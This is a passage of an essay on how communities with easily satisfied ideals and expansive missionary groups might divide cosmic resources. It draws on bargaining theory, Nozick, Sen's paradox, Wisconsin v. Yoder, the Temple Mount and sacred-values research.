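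MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude from the Milky Way example that we should try to give easily satisfied views at least a small share, since nobody can be sure which view of the good is right. Suppose a planner thinks there is a one in a million chance that the valley people's ideal is right, and that otherwise the heralds' ideal is right. If the planner measures both ideals on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the valley people their star adds about a millionth to the expected value of the future and takes away 10⁻²².

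The weak point, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, is how to compare the two scales of value. A vast universe full of believers might count for much more than one contented valley. But even if it counted for a trillion times as much, giving up the star would lose only 10⁻¹⁰ in value, ten thousand times less than the planner expects to gain. The planner could also give stars to a great many other communities. Giving one to every person now alive would use less than a trillionth of the total.

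### Bargaining, markets and votes

The valley people do well in these examples partly because the heralds need their consent. In a market, the valley people would need money or property instead. If everyone on Earth got an equal share of cosmic resources, the 421,200 Amish would own about a million galaxies. The Amish would also have enough if wealth from before advanced AI became permanent ownership of space, the outcome that *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to. A community with a billionth of the world's wealth, roughly the price of a farm, would own 10¹³ stars. Poor heralds would have much better reason to object, because half as many stars would be half as good for them.

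A market works less well for a community that needs one particular place. Nardo expects resources near Earth to be expensive, because they are scarce and many people want them, and distant resources to be cheap. A community that owned a million distant galaxies might therefore be unable to afford one mountain on Earth.

Under majority rule, other voters may ignore a small community, or even ban something that matters a great deal to it and hardly at all to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit even though some people value them highly and they are arguably not very harmful to society. A majority can treat a religious practice the same way, as the Latter-day Saints' loss of plural marriage shows.

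But a small group can have a lot of power when larger ones are evenly matched. Ord mentions independent senators who hold the balance of power and support several government bills in return for the one policy they care about most. The valley people would be ideal partners for any large party, since they want so little. The table is based on 1,000 of them in a world of 8 billion people.

| Procedure | What the valley people get | What this depends on |
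|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | One star | The heralds need their consent |
| Market with equal shares | About 10¹⁵ stars, nearly all of them for sale | Courts protect property |
| Vote with a herald majority | Whatever the heralds allow | The heralds' goodwill |
| Vote with two large parties tied | One star, in return for their votes | The tie continues |

Nardo thinks even a war might produce a sensible division, because each side would fight hardest for what it wanted most. A critic replied that in a real war the winner would probably take everything. The valley people's best hope would be that conquering them wasn't worth it, because Heralds who only wanted stars would not use up two stars' worth of ships to capture one.

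#### Why the date matters

The same procedure can also give very different results depending on when people bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people who bargain while poor may be content with an agreement that covers the wants they can soon satisfy. Once they are rich, only their insatiable wants are left to bargain over.

Suppose the valley people mostly want their valley but would also slightly prefer to own more of the cosmos. A secure valley is worth 99 points to them, and their share of the cosmos adds up to one more point, in proportion to its size. If they bargain before they have a valley, and both sides get nothing if the talks fail, Nash's rule still gives them only *k*, because a larger share would add almost nothing to their 99 points but take a lot from the heralds.

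Now suppose that the valley people already have a secure valley, and the two sides bargain only over what is left. The valley people's gain is their share *x* of the remainder, and the heralds' gain is 1 − *x*. The product *x*(1 − *x*) is largest when each side gets half. The heralds therefore lose half the universe by bargaining after the valley is secure, even though the valley people's values haven't changed.

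The heralds should therefore prefer an early agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine people bargaining before they settle space widely, when they would be trading claims to places nobody has reached. They also argue for starting early because people do not yet know what they would want after much more reflection. The valley people and the heralds might each have grandchildren who prefer the other group's way of life. Until they know, both groups have reason to accept an agreement that would be tolerable either way.

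### What could go wrong for the valley

#### Asking for too little

If the valley people ask for one star and later find they need ten, they will have only a tenth of what they could have had, whereas asking for more than they need does them no harm. They should therefore ask for much more than they expect to need, perhaps a thousand times as much.

The heralds would hardly notice giving the community 1,000*k*. If *k* is one star, 1,000*k* is one part in 10¹⁹ of cosmic resources. The expansion of space puts that many stars out of reach in about a fiftieth of a second, so the heralds would lose more by arguing about the request than by granting it. The share would still be small if the community needed a whole galaxy, since a thousand galaxies are only one part in 20 million of the total. It would stop being negligible if the community needed a hundred-thousandth of everything, because 1,000*k*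 would then be 1 percent.

Nash's rule includes such a margin if the valley people admit they are unsure. Suppose they think one star will probably be enough, but see a one-in-a-billion chance that they will need an average galaxy. A galaxy is only one part in 20 billion of the total, so that small chance outweighs the loss to the heralds, and the rule gives the valley people the whole galaxy.

The number of stars doesn't matter to Heralds whose goal is all or nothing. Even one star would be important to them if it contained people they could never reach.

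#### Growing

A community that keeps doubling will eventually use up even a large margin. A thousandfold margin allows for about ten doublings, which would take the Amish some 200 years at their recent pace. The valley people might do better to agree on a maximum population, or to ask for the right to buy more room later at a fixed price. The heralds would probably prefer the maximum, since a right to buy room for all future descendants has no obvious limit.

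#### Selling too cheaply

Surplus galaxies are useless to the valley people, so they might accept any offer for them. If the heralds are the only possible trading partners, the heralds might get half the cosmos in return for a promise that requires almost nothing of them. The valley people would do better if others with linear ideals competed for the galaxies, or if they first listed everything that could ever threaten their way of life.

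They may also give something up for what they would have had anyway. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust. Paul has to trust that Victoria would not have given the money without the deal, and even she may not be sure. Similarly, the valley people cannot easily tell whether the heralds would have left them alone without a deal.

The heralds might even become a nuisance on purpose. Ord worries that a man who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Similarly, heralds who had never thought of the valley could start broadcasting sermons at it all night and then ask for payment to stop.

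Outright threats are worse. If each side owns half of everything and the heralds can credibly threaten to destroy the valley, the disagreement point falls from (1, ½) to (0, ½). Nash's rule then gives the heralds everything except one star, so the valley people give up the rest of their half to keep the valley they already had. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that threats could undo much of the good that trade might do, and they are not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent them. Laws against blackmail would have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining, which may be difficult when people disagree about what counts as harm.

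#### Losing protection later

The valley people hand over their galaxies once, but they need protection for as long as the valley exists. Nardo considers lasting protection the least likely of the four premises to hold, because agreements made today may not bind whoever is alive in the far future, and attack may prove easier than defense. If the valley people want a 90 percent chance of keeping their star for the five billion years it might shine, the risk of losing it must average no more than about one in 50 billion a year, which is far lower than any treaty has achieved.

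MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful, because they think superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break. But if people cannot trust such an AI to respect human property, as *On Owning Galaxies* argues, the valley people could lose their star however well they bargained.

The valley people could also keep some leverage by handing over their galaxies gradually. Ord notes that people have more reason to keep an agreement if they expect many more rounds, and suggests that both sides could put money into escrow and forfeit it if they broke the deal. The valley people could release their surplus over a million years, as long as the heralds kept their promises. The heralds would lose less than 0.02 percent of the galaxies within reach by waiting, and the valley would be protected for far longer than any state has lasted. But somebody would have to stop the heralds from taking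 the unreleased galaxies, and the valley people would have nothing left to withhold once they had released the last one.

A satiable community should also refuse any agreement with an expiry date. Nardo considers dividing the future by time, so that all resources support ordinary human life for a million years and serve exotic values afterward. The community would then lose its home when the million years ended. Nardo prefers to divide space, partly because people who want only a little still care what happens to their descendants and their sacred places.

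### Owning almost nothing

In its 2026 article on moral public goods, Forethought predicts that people who gain little from extra resources once they have enough may end up controlling few of them. They avoid large risks, so they would not trade a safe holding near Earth for a larger, distant one that might turn out to be occupied. People with linear preferences would take that risk, and Forethought expects them to acquire most of the resources that everyone else starts with.

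This caution can be strong. Someone with the slowly flattening curve who owns one average galaxy already has 53 percent of the greatest possible value, so they would refuse to stake it on a coin toss for the whole cosmos. A herald with one galaxy, however, would stake it on a one-in-10-billion chance of winning everything. Most heralds who gambled like this would lose their galaxy, but the rare winners would own nearly everything.

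Sales could have the same effect without any gambling. A rough guess by MacAskill and Moorhouse implies that about one person in ten would have approximately linear preferences. If everyone started with an equal share and the other nine-tenths sold what they didn't need, that one-tenth would end up with almost all the galaxies. The buyers would include the heralds, but also people who wanted to fill space with copies of themselves.

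People with a purely communal ideal have no reason to mind this in itself, and they are better protected against bad luck than the heralds. Nardo cites an estimate that humanity could control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before it met expanding alien civilizations. The valley people would then still have their star, but the heralds would lose more than 99.8 percent of the 20 billion galaxies they had hoped for.

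A satiable community should care how much its neighbors own if ownership brings power. A community with one star among neighbors who own billions of galaxies cannot defend itself or outvote anyone, so it depends completely on its agreement with them. Selling its surplus is reasonable if the guarantees are good, but selling all of it before testing them would be reckless.

Few people have only a communal ideal. Valley people who also cared about strangers, like the Amish carpenter who rebuilds houses after a flood, would want to know what the buyer planned to do with the galaxies. At 10 billion people per star, half the cosmos could hold 5 × 10³¹ people. The valley people may not need any of that space, but they might refuse to sell it to someone who would mistreat the people living there.

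## Conflicts that more resources cannot settle

Valley people who refuse to sell galaxies to a cruel buyer have a preference about other people's lives. Satisfying that preference takes no stars, but it conflicts with what the buyer wants, and a larger universe would not reduce the conflict. A larger universe also would not reduce the conflict between two peoples who want the same hill. An ideal that needs very few resources can therefore still be hard to accommodate.

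### Imperialists, missionaries and people who want to be left alone

In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick sorted utopians by what they want for everyone else. The imperialistic utopian "countenances the forcing of everyone into one pattern of community." The missionary utopian hopes to "persuade or convince everyone" but will not force them. The existential utopian wants a certain kind of community to exist for those who choose it, "though not necessarily universally." The valley people are existential utopians, and the heralds are missionary ones as long as they only preach.

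Nozick proposed a framework in which people may found, join or leave any community but may not impose one on others. He thought existential utopians, who want their kind of community to exist but don't need it to be universal, could support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries, who want everyone to join their kind of community willingly, would support it too. Imperialists, who would force everyone into one kind of community, would oppose it until everyone agreed with them.

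Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains why Nozick's framework treats these groups differently. People's wishes about their own communities can in principle all be met, because people who want different things can live in different places. The same is not true of wishes about other people's communities, since if two groups each want everyone to live their way, at most one can succeed. The framework forbids only the imperialists' conquests, so they may still live as they like at home, but both they and the missionaries will be partly dissatisfied as long as anyone disagrees with them.

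One critic objected that the framework forces its own ideal on communities that would prefer a different one. Bader accepts this but replies that every arrangement between communities imposes something on someone, and that this one is at least compatible with every wish people have about their own community. The reply will persuade people who already want a world that is good for each person by that person's own standards. Heralds who believe that unreached people go to hell will not be satisfied, because the reply doesn't count their wishes about others.

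The political theorist Chandran Kukathas doubts that a state could run such a framework. His chapter *E pluribus plurum* (2011) rejects Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to a minimal state, one that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas argues that even this state would have to collect taxes, which might ruin communities that produce little surplus. It would also have to decide how easy it should be to leave a community. It would end up offering its own way of life, which it could defend by force. Kukathas therefore prefers anarchy. Natural Rights Libertarian answers that Nozick was describing an ideal state rather than a real one, and that places without a state are violent and chaotic.

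The Amish have already had a dispute of this kind over taxes. In 1961 US tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused to pay into Social Security because he believed the church should look after its own old people. Congress exempted self-employed Amish in 1965. Byler would have refused to pay even if he had been rich, because he objected to joining the scheme at all. The valley people could easily support a court with their surplus stars, so Kukathas's worry about poor communities would matter less, but his question about how easy it should be to leave would still need an answer.

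### Two listeners and one sermon

People who accept the same framework can still come into conflict if they care about one another's private choices. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for making collective choices can always satisfy two modest principles: that at least two people each have the final say over some private matter, and that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks the preferred outcome higher. Sen's example was about who should read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same problem can arise over who should hear a sermon.

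Suppose a herald is about to preach outside the valley, and one seat is free. Ruth, an elder, thinks the sermon is harmful, but she would rather hear it herself than let young Tom hear it, because she knows how to answer it. Tom wants to go, but he would rather Ruth went, because he thinks the sermon might soften her.

| Outcome | Ruth's ranking | Tom's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | 1 | 3 |
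| Ruth goes | 2 | 1 |
| Tom goes | 3 | 2 |

The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Ruth has the final say between going herself and leaving the seat empty. She prefers to stay at home, so an empty seat is better than Ruth going.
2. Tom has the same say about himself. He prefers to go, so Tom going is better than an empty seat.
3. Tom going is therefore better than Ruth going.
4. But both of them would rather Ruth went than Tom, so Ruth going is better than Tom going.

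Suppose Tom gains 2 points if Ruth hears a sermon and 1 if he hears it himself, while Ruth loses 2 points if Tom hears it and 1 if she hears it herself. A bigger hall would not settle their conflict, because Tom wants both of them to hear the sermon and Ruth wants neither of them to hear it.

| Who hears the sermon | Ruth's points | Tom's points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth only | −1 | 2 |
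| Tom only | −2 | 1 |
| Both | −3 | 3 |

Ruth is better off staying at home whatever Tom does, and Tom is better off going whatever Ruth does. If each decides freely, Tom goes alone, although both would have preferred Ruth to go alone. Building more lecture halls would not change these preferences, however many were built.

Ruth and Tom could make a moral trade, in which she attends and he promises never to listen. Some of Sen's critics thought this solved the problem, since people can bargain away their rights. Sen replied that people who value liberty might not want such a contract, and that enforcing it would mean spying on their private lives. Tom could play a recording at night, so enforcing his promise would require someone to search his room.

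Another solution is to ignore preferences about other people's private choices. Tom then goes to the sermon, even though Ruth wants him to stay at home. The elders would probably reject this solution because they see Tom's faith as part of the community's continuity rather than his private business.

### Rival missions

Two groups with nearly identical missions may have very little to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about spiritual worship but worship different deities, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. They expect Annie and Bob each to gain more from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both deities at once, whereas worshipping in a forest could serve both Claudia's goal and either worshipper's.

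Suppose Annie and Claudia each own half of a group of planets. A planet with a few temples in a protected forest might be worth 90 percent as much to Annie as one devoted entirely to worship, and 90 percent as much to Claudia as an untouched one. If they run every planet this way, each gets 90 percent of the greatest possible value, instead of the 50 percent she would get if they split the planets. Annie and Bob have no similar compromise available, so each stays at 50 percent.

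The figure of 90 percent is generous, because an environmentalist who wants planets without people would compete with both worshippers. But some worshippers would be more flexible than Annie and Bob, since many Hindus would see nothing wrong with honoring two deities in one temple.

Annie and Bob can at least divide the planets. They can't divide a listener who will join only one faith. Suppose that each mission wins converts in proportion to its spending on preachers, so that if Annie spends *a* and Bob spends *b*, Annie wins the share

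*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If both spend a million times as much, each still wins half the listeners. Let *V* be the resources that winning every listener would be worth to either of them. Annie's gain is then *V* × *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*, and the only point where neither can do better by spending a little more or less is when both spend *V*/4. Each wins listeners worth *V*/2 and is left with *V*/4 after paying for the preachers. If they agreed to send one preacher each, they would divide the listeners the same way and each gain almost twice as much.

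Protestant missionaries have made agreements of this kind. In 1901 several American denominations divided the Philippines into territories to avoid competing for the same villages. They could do this because most of them thought that Methodist and Presbyterian converts would both be saved. Annie would find it harder to leave half the planets to Bob, even if the treaty didn't reduce her total number of converts, because she would have to agree in advance to abandon particular people to what she considers a false god.

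### The last closed community

Some heralds count their mission as a success only if every being accepts their message. Of the four goals of mission, this is the hardest to reach by persuasion. These heralds value a universe with 999,999 believing communities and one closed valley no more than a universe in which nobody has listened. They would give nearly all their stars for the valley's free acceptance, but the valley's people have no use for the stars and cannot sell a sincere change of belief. More planets would make complete success less likely if they allowed more closed communities to form.

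North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is the nearest thing on Earth to such a valley. Its people have often driven visitors away with arrows. Indian law forbids outsiders to come within five nautical miles, partly because the islanders probably have little immunity to common diseases. In November 2018 John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, paid fishermen to take him there, and the islanders killed him. He had wondered in his diary whether the island was Satan's last stronghold. Some evangelicals called him a martyr, while others thought he had recklessly endangered the people he wanted to save. The island probably has no more than a few hundred inhabitants, so it hardly affects any score based on numbers or shares, but under the all-or-nothing score it matters as much as the whole of India.

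That score is difficult to apply consistently. For any religion that now seeks converts, most people in history died without hearing its message. If those people count, the mission has already failed, and converting the valley cannot change that. If the heralds trust God to deal justly with the dead, they could also trust God to deal justly with the valley people.

The heralds might answer that nobody could have reached a Stone Age hunter, but they can reach the valley, and God will ask whether they tried. This is a good answer, but it changes the goal. If God asks them to try, heralds who have made an honest offer at the gate have done their duty, even if the valley people send them away.

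### Children and the right to leave

When a community turns missionaries away, the decision may not represent everyone in it. The elders may want to keep them out while some of the elders' children would like to hear the sermon, and a ten-year-old may not know that anyone has offered to preach.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers near New Glarus, two of them Old Order Amish and one from a related church, refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after eighth grade. A local court fined them $5 each. The Supreme Court ruled that punishing them violated their freedom of religion.

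The parents' best argument was that high school would take their children away just as they were learning to be Amish adults. Their expert witness, the sociologist John Hostetler, said that compulsory attendance could eventually destroy the Old Order Amish community. The judges thought one or two more years of school would do little for teenagers already learning farming and housekeeping from their parents. They also saw no evidence that people who left the Amish became a burden on society.

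Wisconsin's best argument concerned people who would leave the community. A 20-year-old with eight years of schooling has fewer ways to earn a living outside it and may stay only for that reason. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, noted that only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own views. He wanted to hear from the others, since a child might hope to become "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer."

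The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, so adults should keep important choices open until the children can make them. But every upbringing closes off some choices. A child who spends 12 years in a city school will probably never become an Amish farmer, since few outsiders join. That child can still read about the Amish and visit them in Ohio, while a child in a fully closed valley may never learn that oceanographers exist.

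Most people born Amish stay, which could mean that they like the life or that leaving is too hard. The Amish do not baptize children, and they generally shun only those who leave after baptism, so young people have some time to decide. Their decision to stay would be stronger evidence of consent if those who leave had more schooling and knew more people outside the community.

Space could make leaving a community much harder. If a community were surrounded by 100 light years of unsettled space, a discontented 18-year-old would be at least a century's travel from the nearest outsider. Someone traveling at nearly the speed of light would age much less than that on the way, but could never see their parents again. Nozick recognized that moving between communities can be expensive and that some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He did not work out how to guarantee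 freedom of movement when a community wants to restrict it.

Ships would be the easy thing to provide for people who wanted to leave. If 15 percent of a valley of 1,000 people left in each generation, they would need about 150 seats. They would also need to know that they could leave, speak a language that somebody outside understood, and have somewhere to live when they arrived. Elders who wanted to keep them could obstruct all of this without physically stopping anyone from leaving.

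### One hill in Jerusalem

People who move elsewhere cannot take a holy site with them. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is a walled platform of about 35 acres, one part in 3.6 billion of Earth's surface. Jews revere it as their holiest place and the site of their two ancient temples. Muslims call it the Noble Sanctuary, and many believe that Muhammad ascended to heaven from there. It contains al-Aqsa Mosque and the Dome of the Rock.

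Two peoples who want the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, cannot both have sole possession of it, and neither would accept a substitute. Since 1967 Israel has controlled security at the site, while an Islamic trust backed by Jordan has administered it. Under the usual arrangement, non-Muslims may visit but only Muslims may pray there. Israeli police have enforced the ban on Jewish prayer less strictly in recent years, which has led to protests.

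How much the two sides' ideals conflict depends on the strand of belief. Israel's Chief Rabbinate has long warned Jews not to enter the site, because they might walk on the holiest ground while ritually impure. Many Orthodox Jews believe that God or the Messiah will rebuild the Temple, so, like others who leave the end of history to God, they don't need to own the site beforehand. A smaller group of activists wants to build a third temple now, and many of them would put it where the Dome of the Rock stands.

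Around the time of the Camp David summit in 2000, negotiators discussed dividing sovereignty over the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, in Jerusalem. The Palestinians would have sovereignty over the surface and Israel over the ground underneath, where remains of the temples may lie. Another proposal was to leave sovereignty to God. The negotiators did not reach an agreement.

Another option is to divide time. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims share the Cave of the Patriarchs, where both believe Abraham is buried. The authorities partitioned the building after an Israeli settler murdered 29 Muslim worshippers there in 1994. On most days each community prays in its own section, and for ten days a year each has the whole building to itself. The arrangement depends on soldiers guarding the site.

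Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how much each side minds the other's presence. If sole possession is worth 1 to each side, exclusion is worth 0 and sharing is worth *s*, both prefer sharing to a fair coin toss when *s* is more than one half. For a believer who sees the other side's worship as desecration, *s* may be close to 0. A coin toss would then have a higher expected value, but hardly anyone would agree to settle the ownership of a holy place that way.

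### When an offer makes people angrier

Since space is no substitute for the hill, negotiators might offer money or security instead. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond to such offers by surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person read about a hypothetical peace deal in which their side gave up something important. For the settlers this was land in the West Bank and Gaza, for the refugees the right to return to their families' former homes in Israel, and for the students sovereignty over Jerusalem.

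The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of the deal:

- the compromise alone
- the same compromise with a material benefit, such as money or a life free of violence
- the same compromise with a symbolic sacrifice by the other side, which would give up something it held sacred.

An issue counted as sacred to people who said their side should never give it up, however great the benefit. Forty-six percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and more than 80 percent of the refugees said this.

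Among people who held the issue sacred, Ginges and colleagues found that the material offer increased violent opposition to the deal, while the symbolic sacrifice reduced it. An ordinary bargaining model would predict that people prefer the deal with the material offer to the deal without it, since the offer adds a benefit and takes nothing away. The offer seems to have made them see the deal as a sale instead of a painful compromise. People willing to compromise over the issue did not react this way to the material offer.

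These answers were about imaginary deals, so they show what people said about violence, not what they would have done. Less violent opposition also does not mean agreement. But the backlash does not seem limited to one conflict. In a Library of Social Science article (2018), the anthropologist Scott Atran reports that research with Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians found that offers of money or safety can backfire.

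For *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod also interviewed leaders in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Mousa Abu Marzook of Hamas angrily rejected the idea of giving up the right of return in exchange for American aid, but said an Israeli apology would be important as a beginning. In *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007) similarly conclude that a settlement may require concessions that acknowledge the opponent's core concerns.

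Nash bargaining treats extra resources as a gain however they are offered. If the valley people are like the settlers and refugees in the experiments, heralds who offer a thousand galaxies for the right to teach the valley's children may do worse than heralds who offer none. The heralds might do better by publicly admitting that the valley people are entitled to raise their own children. That would require no resources, but some heralds would find it harder than giving up galaxies because they believe every child has a right to hear the message.

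### Terms that both sides might accept

#### A hearing, and room to grow

A growing community needs land and heralds need listeners, so the heralds could promise the community a new planet whenever the old one filled up, in return for a regular hearing. The hearing could be very short. One full-time preacher for every million people, working 2,000 hours a year, could give each valley of 1,000 people two hours a year. The elders could insist that the preacher speak only to adults and only at the gate.

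This would probably satisfy heralds who want everyone to have heard the message. Heralds who want everyone to accept it would ask for more, and those with an all-or-nothing score could not promise to stop asking. The experiments also suggest that the two sides should not describe the planet as a payment. They might do better if each acknowledged the other's duty, the valley people's to keep their calendar and the heralds' to speak.

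#### A year outside

An exit right could be equally specific. For example, everyone who turned 18 could spend a year outside the valley, with a place to live, lessons in the outside language and a guaranteed right to return. The heralds would probably be glad to pay, since the visitors would be free to listen to them. The unsettled zone around the valley would have to be small or contain at least one inhabited station.

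A generous right to leave is less of a threat to communities with large families. The Amish would keep growing even if half their children left, whereas losing even a few members could endanger the Druze in Israel. Elders in a small closed community may therefore resist such a right because they fear the community will die out, even if they have no wish to control anyone. Outsiders who think the right belongs to each child will answer that a community has no claim on people who want to leave.

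#### Goods that everyone values

Rival believers may also share lesser aims, such as feeding the hungry. In its 2026 article on moral public goods, Forethought models how much they could gain by pursuing these aims together. In the model, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it for a personal project that nobody else values, such as simulations of themselves, or for a shared good that everyone values a thousandth as much, such as civilizations of happy people. If a galaxy used for the shared good is worth 1 point to everyone, a galaxy used for a personal project is worth 1,000 points to its owner.

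| What people do | Points for the person deciding |
|---|---|
| Everyone pursues their own project | 1,000 |
| Everyone funds the shared good | 1,000,000 |
| Everyone else funds it, but this person does not | 1,000,999 |
| This person funds it, but nobody else does | 1 |

If everyone cooperates, each person gets a thousand times as much value by their own standards, although they still prefer their own projects. Cooperation benefits them only if more than a thousand people take part. If only Annie and Bob did, they would get 2 points each instead of 1,000. Ten large churches with the same values, each bargaining as a single bloc, would not fund the shared good either, but their members might if they bargained individually.

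The third row shows the free-rider problem. Each person gains 999 points by keeping their own galaxy, whatever the others do, and if everyone does this, they all end up with 1,000 points. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would prevent free-riding. But Forethought calls this contract brittle, because one irrational or misjudged person would stop it from taking effect. If each of a million people had a one in 100,000 chance of not signing, it would take effect about one time in 22,000.

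A contract that needs only 900,000 signatures could survive some refusals, but it again tempts people to leave signing to others. Suppose signatures beyond the 900,000th are wasted. Someone who signs needlessly loses 1,000 points, while someone whose signature completes the deal gains 899,000. Signing therefore makes sense only if the chance of being decisive is at least about 1/900 of the chance of being unnecessary. If people know only that between 850,000 and 950,000 others will sign, with each number equally likely, the chance of being decisive is about one in 100,000 and the chance of being unnecessary is about one half, so nobody should sign. In Forethought's own model, such contracts also usually fail in populations of thousands to tens of millions, unless the gains are enormous.

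People might even alter their own minds to avoid paying. Someone who knows that a contract is coming could make themselves stop caring about the shared good, so that the organizers would leave them out and the others would fund it. Forethought doubts that any voluntary scheme can fully solve these problems and thinks a government that taxes people is the best approach for now. Taxation would raise Kukathas's objection again, since the valley people might refuse to pay for a good that their faith forbids, as Byler did.

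Satiable communities have much less reason to free-ride. If the valley people care about the shared good at all, they will give their surplus to it without a contract, because they would give up only empty space. The temptation is stronger for communities like the heralds, who could always use another galaxy for their mission and would have to give up believers to feed strangers.

The model also depends on how people's values are structured. Most people today do not give a larger share of their income to charity when they learn that a charity is more effective than they thought. If people always spend a fixed share on shared goods, cooperation lets them get more of those goods for the same spending, but it does not lead anyone to spend more.

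People will not necessarily choose the goods that everyone values. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundredth as much as a personal project, and goods valued by everyone a ten-thousandth as much. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists is then worth ten times as much as cooperating with all 10 billion people on Earth. The same arithmetic applies to a billion believers who value the spread of their own faith, so a scheme to fund shared goods could end up funding rival missions. Threats could also destroy the gains, since an enemy can threaten all the members of a group at once if they care about the same things.
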